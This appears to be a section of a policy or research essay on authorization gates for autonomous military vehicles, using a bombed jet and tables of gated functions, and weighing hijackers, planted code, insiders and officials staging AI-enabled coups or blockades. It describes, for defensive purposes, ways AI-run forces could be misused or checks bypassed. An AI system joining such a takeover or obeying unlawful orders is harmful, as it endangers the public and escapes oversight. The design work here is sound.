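An authorization gate covers only the functions that someone has listed. Wu and colleagues define the boundary for AI-generated actions as the last point where a system can still deny an action before it has an outside effect, but they apply this only to declared paths. Lists of weapon functions are a risky starting point for vehicles. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, count the launching platform as part of the weapon system, and their examples of engagement tasks include tracking targets, aiming, homing and detonation. A designer who gated all of these could still fail to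 stop a supply truck from driving into a crowd, because the truck can do so without tracking or aiming at anything. It is safer to start with the hardware and ask what harm each motor, latch and electrical output could do, because a vehicle has a limited number of them.

### A jet with two bombs

Take the uncrewed jet from the opening example, with two bombs on its racks and an engine that any onboard software can control. Let E mean that the engine starts, B that the bombs drop without an order, D that the jet dives into something, and U that it carries an undeclared payload to a target. Assume that the undeclared payload has its own trigger. While the jet is parked, the formula for serious harm is

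E ∧ (B ∨ D ∨ U)

Someone could also set fire to the parked jet, but they wouldn't need any of its functions to do so.

A gate on the bomb racks makes B false but does not affect D or U. Adding a launch gate that controls the engine start makes E false, which makes the whole formula false. While the jet is parked, the launch gate is a cut set by itself and the rack gate adds nothing.

After an authorized takeoff, E is true and the formula becomes

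B ∨ D ∨ U

The launch gate now blocks nothing, and each remaining path needs its own gate. The rack gate still blocks B. Enforced scope means that an onboard monitor keeps the jet within the area, altitude and speed limits in its signed order. This blocks the parts of D and U outside those limits.

| Path to serious harm | Rack gate only | Rack and launch gates | Rack and launch gates with enforced scope |
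|---|---|---|---|
| Start the parked jet and dive it into a town | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Start the parked jet and deliver an undeclared explosive | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Drop the bombs in flight without an order | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Divert the airborne jet and dive outside its permitted area | Open | Open | Blocked |
| Deliver an undeclared explosive outside the permitted area | Open | Open | Blocked |
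| Dive at something inside the permitted area | Open | Open | Open |
| Deliver an undeclared explosive inside the permitted area | Open | Open | Open |

Enforced scope can make a large difference even though two paths remain open. With an hour of fuel left, the jet could fly 900 km in any direction, putting about 2.5 million square kilometres within reach. A permitted area of 100 km by 40 km is about 640 times smaller, and officials can choose one with few people in it.

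The designer can also restrict dives inside the area. This jet has no lawful reason to hit anything, so the monitor could enforce a minimum altitude everywhere except the landing approach, with no exception for collisions. An altitude limit doesn't stop the jet from carrying undeclared explosives, so inspectors have to find those before the officials sign.

A hijacker could also exploit a valid strike order, because it allows the racks to release the bombs. If the order names only the 4,000-square-kilometre area, the hijacker could bomb anything in it. The order should therefore name the target too, and the gate should keep the racks shut until the jet is in a position to hit that target.

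All of this fails if the flight software can edit the limits, so the stored map, the altitude floor and the list of people whose signatures count must sit behind the gate too. Changes to them could follow a rule from Wu and colleagues' specification, where a local policy can add restrictions to the central policy but can't weaken it. On the jet, a base commander could shrink the permitted area, while enlarging it would take the full set of signatures. Shrinking the area still needs some authorization, because a hijacker who could do it at will might use the monitor's turns to steer the jet towards a place of their choosing.

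### Which functions on which vehicles

The next table applies the method to six vehicles. Its ratings come from analyzing the physical differences between the vehicles, not from established military doctrine. "Strict" means three of five officials must sign. "Light" means one officer can sign for a whole unit, perhaps for a day. "No" means no signature is needed. Arming applies only if the vehicle carries a purpose-built warhead.

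| Vehicle | Launch | Propulsion during the trip | Area and speed limits | Permission to collide | Payload stations | Arming | Changes to the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | Light | No | Light | No | Strict | Strict | Light |
| One-way attack drone | Strict | No | Strict | Strict | None fitted | Strict | Strict |
| Ramming interceptor | Light | No | Strict | Strict | None fitted | Light | Strict |
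| Heavy truck or ground robot | Light | Light | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Large vessel | Strict | Light | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Jet with bombs | Strict | No | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict | Strict |

The propulsion column depends on what each vehicle does when the power goes off. A truck can stop and an aircraft can't, while a vessel stops slowly and then drifts. If it slows at 0.1 m/s² from 15 m/s, it travels more than a kilometre before it stops. That is acceptable in open water but dangerous in a harbour, where protection has to come mainly from the speed limit.

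Three officials could approve a truck's speed limit near people once and leave it in force for months, while one officer signs for each day's driving. Large vessels sail seldom enough for three officials to approve every voyage as well as the limits. It is also practical for them to approve each attack drone flight.

The interceptor's collision permission is stricter than its arming permission because it might do harm without the charge, and limits on what it is allowed to hit protect people on the ground whether or not the charge is live. The quadcopter will seldom kill anyone by impact, but it can drop a grenade, so the gate matters most at its payload station. Its area limits mainly keep it away from airports.

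Some of these entries are close judgments. An army that flies quadcopters only over empty training ranges could reasonably drop the launch gate, but an army that keeps thousands of them in a depot near a city might want a strict gate.

### How the answer changes with the attacker

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own models internally, names three possible participants in an AI-enabled coup: the AI system itself, people with privileged access to it, and people with rogue access. These correspond fairly well to faulty or malicious flight software, an insider, and a remote hijacker, each of which could bypass an authorization check in different ways.

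Launch gates and enforced limits provide most of the protection against a remote hijacker, who can't load a vehicle. The payload-station gate matters only if the crew has already attached something dangerous. With all three in place, the hijacker can do harm only within the limits of an order that somebody else obtained.

Planted code or a software fault can do less than a technician, but it can affect every vehicle that runs the software at once. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that if AI systems from one project design most military systems in a hurry, the military systems may share much of their software. A few vulnerabilities could then compromise most of them. Launch gates and separate monitors both reduce this risk, but identical monitors carry the same risk on a smaller scale. Even if nobody can forge an order, a map that omits a new suburb leaves that suburb unprotected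 from every vehicle that uses the map.

A technician with tools can attach an undeclared payload or cover a sensor, so inspection and payload checks matter much more here than against the other two. But the technician has to work on one vehicle at a time, so if each job takes 20 minutes, one person can alter 24 vehicles in an eight-hour shift. Musandu proposed that a weapon neutralize its onboard weapons if non-hostile people capture it and destroy itself if hostile people do. That wouldn't help much against a technician, whose access looks like ordinary maintenance.

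The hardest insiders to guard against are officials who can obtain valid signatures. If three of the five signers agree to misuse the fleet, or a leader appoints five loyal people, every order passes the check. Putting more functions behind the check doesn't help, because the same signers can authorize those too.

### When the officials are the threat

Most work on this problem since 2025 is about small groups using AI-run forces to stage coups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists political subversion, backdoors, insiders' hidden instructions and cyberattack as ways to take over an automated military. The attackers might be foreign enemies, employees of the companies that built it, or leaders already in office. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so control of part of an army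 may be enough. Forethought's hypothetical scenarios assume AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. But the concern about command doesn't depend entirely on that assumption, because even a simple autopilot can't refuse an order on principle.

Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes this discretion as one of the things that keep a government tied to its population. *Law-Following AI* calls government AI agents that don't follow the law "AI henchmen" and argues that they may be much more willing than human employees to obey unlawful orders. Lawfare adds that human subordinates fear prosecution, whereas nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent.

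A signed order restores some of that discretion, because a signer can refuse and a prosecutor can later identify who agreed. But a fleet of 10,000 vehicles under a three-of-five rule needs only three willing people, whereas any of the several hundred soldiers in a battalion might object.

Forethought offers two ways to spread control of autonomous weapons among more people. An army could give each junior officer a small group of weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through those officers. Or it could let large groups operate together but require several people to approve their orders, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and possibly a court that can veto unlawful orders. An authorization gate suits either arrangement, since each vehicle could be set to accept only its own officers' keys, or the number of required signatures could rise with the number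 of vehicles.

Both arrangements depend on who controls the list of valid keys, because a leader who can replace the signers overnight doesn't need to persuade them. Changing that list should therefore require the most signatures, including some from outside the military, and perhaps a delay of several days before new keys work. The delay is a drawback in wartime, when signers may die and the army has to replace them quickly.

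### Coercion without striking

Armed vehicles can also help a plotter who never fires their weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, combat robots surround the White House while the head of an AI project declares himself head of state. In another, thousands of small drones patrol a capital and suppress opposition. A gate on the weapons might stay shut during much of either event. People in the street can't see whether a warhead is locked, so a locked vehicle may frighten them as much as an unlocked one.

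Unarmed vehicles can form a blockade. Suppose a city has 40 road exits, and a single truck parked sideways can block each one. Forty supply trucks, 0.4% of a fleet of 10,000, could block every exit without exceeding walking pace or touching anyone. A vessel anchored in a harbour entrance could similarly stop other ships.

Limits on speed, collision and arming would not prevent a drone from being used for surveillance. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it could put pressure on the government. Camera drones could contribute by following organizers home.

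A gate that covers only lethal functions cannot prevent these uses. Launch and area limits can prevent some of them, because they control where vehicles may go even when no one plans to shoot. Officials could put domestic streets outside every standing order, so that a unit would need a strict order to leave its base. Forethought tentatively suggests a ban on AI weapons firing on a country's own citizens. That ban would not stop the robots from surrounding the White House, whereas an area limit would keep them away unless someone signed an order allowing them there.

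*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) requires more broadly that an AI model's output not directly trigger kinetic, coercive or strategically consequential action. This is the right scope for a policy, but a gate can't measure coercion. Ten trucks at a bridge might be a blockade or a relief convoy. The gate can check where the trucks are and how long they stay, but the officials have to judge their purpose. The gate could also prevent a drone from sending or storing video of people outside the permitted area. Locking the camera completely would be impractical if the drone uses it to navigate.

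### Four rival designs

A warhead-only gate makes the most sense for one-way attack drones, where the explosive holds nearly all of the combined energy. It is probably the cheapest design, and it doesn't interfere with flight. It could be enough for an army that owned only attack drones and worried mainly about destroyed buildings. In an army with many trucks, it would leave the heaviest vehicles uncovered.

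A launch gate works best for weapons that spend nearly all their time in storage, such as a reserve of missiles or attack drones. If a drone waits in a warehouse for two years and then makes one flight, the gate protects it until that flight and requires only one order. It also needs no cameras, maps or collision predictions. It gives much less protection for a truck that is on the road for ten hours a day.

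Enforced motion limits suit those trucks and any other reusable vehicle that regularly moves near people. This is the only one of the four designs that restricts where and how a vehicle moves after somebody has authorized the trip, but it also has the most ways to fail because it depends on sensors. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) gives limits similar importance, basing its rules for lethal autonomous weapons on certification, authority, restriction and accountability. It is a theoretical proposal to the US military and presumably wouldn't cover an unarmed truck.

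Caps on how many vehicles one order can move are meant to guard against an official who misuses a valid key. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries about too few "fingers on the button". Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) puts the number of drones in his warning at 10 million. A cap limits how much force a few people can use, though it doesn't make any single vehicle safer.

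A cap on the number of vehicles per order is easy to get around. If one order could cover at most 1,000 vehicles, a fleet of 10 million would need 10,000 orders. Three officials who each spent 30 seconds on every order would finish in about 83 hours, or roughly ten working days. That delay might give others time to notice, but the same three people could still launch the whole fleet.

Limiting each signer works better. If every vehicle needs three signatures and each official can support at most C active vehicles, someone who controls k keys can move at most

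N = kC / 3

vehicles. With C set at 50, three corrupt officials could move 50 vehicles and thirty could move 500. Using a whole fleet of 10,000 at once would take 600 officials, which is close to the size of a battalion. This largely answers the worry that more signers mean more keys to steal, because each stolen key would now be worth much less.

A vehicle without a radio link can't detect how many others are moving, so the device that holds each official's key would have to count the vehicles it authorizes and sign no order that would exceed the limit. Each order must also list its vehicles' serial numbers. Disconnected vehicles have no shared record of used permissions, so two of them could otherwise accept copies of the same order.

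These designs can work together, and a mixed force would probably want each of them on some of its vehicles. If the force could afford only one addition to warhead gates, launch gates would make sense for stored weapons and motion limits for trucks in daily use.

### The ungated truck

One objection is that an attacker who can't use a gated army truck will steal or rent a civilian one. For a single attack, this is largely right. The benefit of a gate is how much more harm the attacker could do with the gated vehicle than with the best substitute. For one supply truck, that difference may be close to zero. There seems to be no data on how often attackers who faced such a gate would switch vehicles, give up or try to corrupt a signer.

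The objection is weaker for a fleet. Driving 1,000 ordinary trucks into crowds on the same afternoon takes about 1,000 willing drivers, any of whom might warn the police. Someone who controls the software of 1,000 self-driving army trucks needs no drivers and could start them all within minutes. Civilian substitutes for armed jets and loitering munitions are also much harder to find than substitutes for trucks.

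This reply depends on civilian vehicles staying hard to command in large numbers. If haulage companies run big self-driving fleets without gates, an attacker could get the same scale and speed from them. Forethought argues that capability matters more than intended function, so general-purpose robots that someone could quickly repurpose for a coup need guardrails similar to those for military systems. The same reasoning would apply to a haulage fleet. An army that gated its own trucks and ignored civilian ones would protect its property from misuse, but it might not make the public much safer.

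### Failures and delay

Military users object on more practical grounds that each added check can stop a valid mission. Suppose each check wrongly refuses one valid order in 1,000, and the failures are independent. With one check per trip, a fleet that makes 50,000 trips a day loses about 50 of them. With seven checks per trip, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999⁷, or about 0.7%, and the fleet loses about 350 trips a day.

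The army can reduce this loss by reserving the full set of checks for vehicles that could do great harm with fewer. If 45,000 of the trips need two checks and 5,000 need seven, the fleet loses about 125 trips a day. That is still two and a half times the loss with a single check per trip, and commanders would have to decide whether the protection was worth it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar balance in the law of negligence, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm it could prevent.

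Delay matters most for interceptors. A supply vessel can wait an hour for three signatures without much trouble, but in the 30 seconds one official spends reading an order, a Shahed at 50 m/s flies 1.5 km and a jet-powered drone at 500 km/h flies more than 4 km. Officials therefore have to approve an interceptor's collision limits before the raid, so that the officer on duty can launch at once.

Any estimate of residual harm also has to account for the number of vehicles. A 1 kg quadcopter would fall below almost any energy threshold. Ten thousand of them have only about a third of the kinetic energy of one truck at motorway speed, yet they could hit 10,000 different people or watch a whole city. An army should therefore apply its threshold to the largest group that one order or one software fault could move. Small drones that would need only light checks individually would need strict ones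 when one program controls thousands of them.

Competition will discourage armies from adopting these gates. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders who compare speed and cost will replace human operators with AI. It suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep human control of their forces. If both sides accepted the same gates, the delay would put neither at much of a disadvantage. But inspectors can't tell from the outside which functions a gate covers, so each side would need access to the wiring and software of the other's weapons, which few armies would willingly allow.
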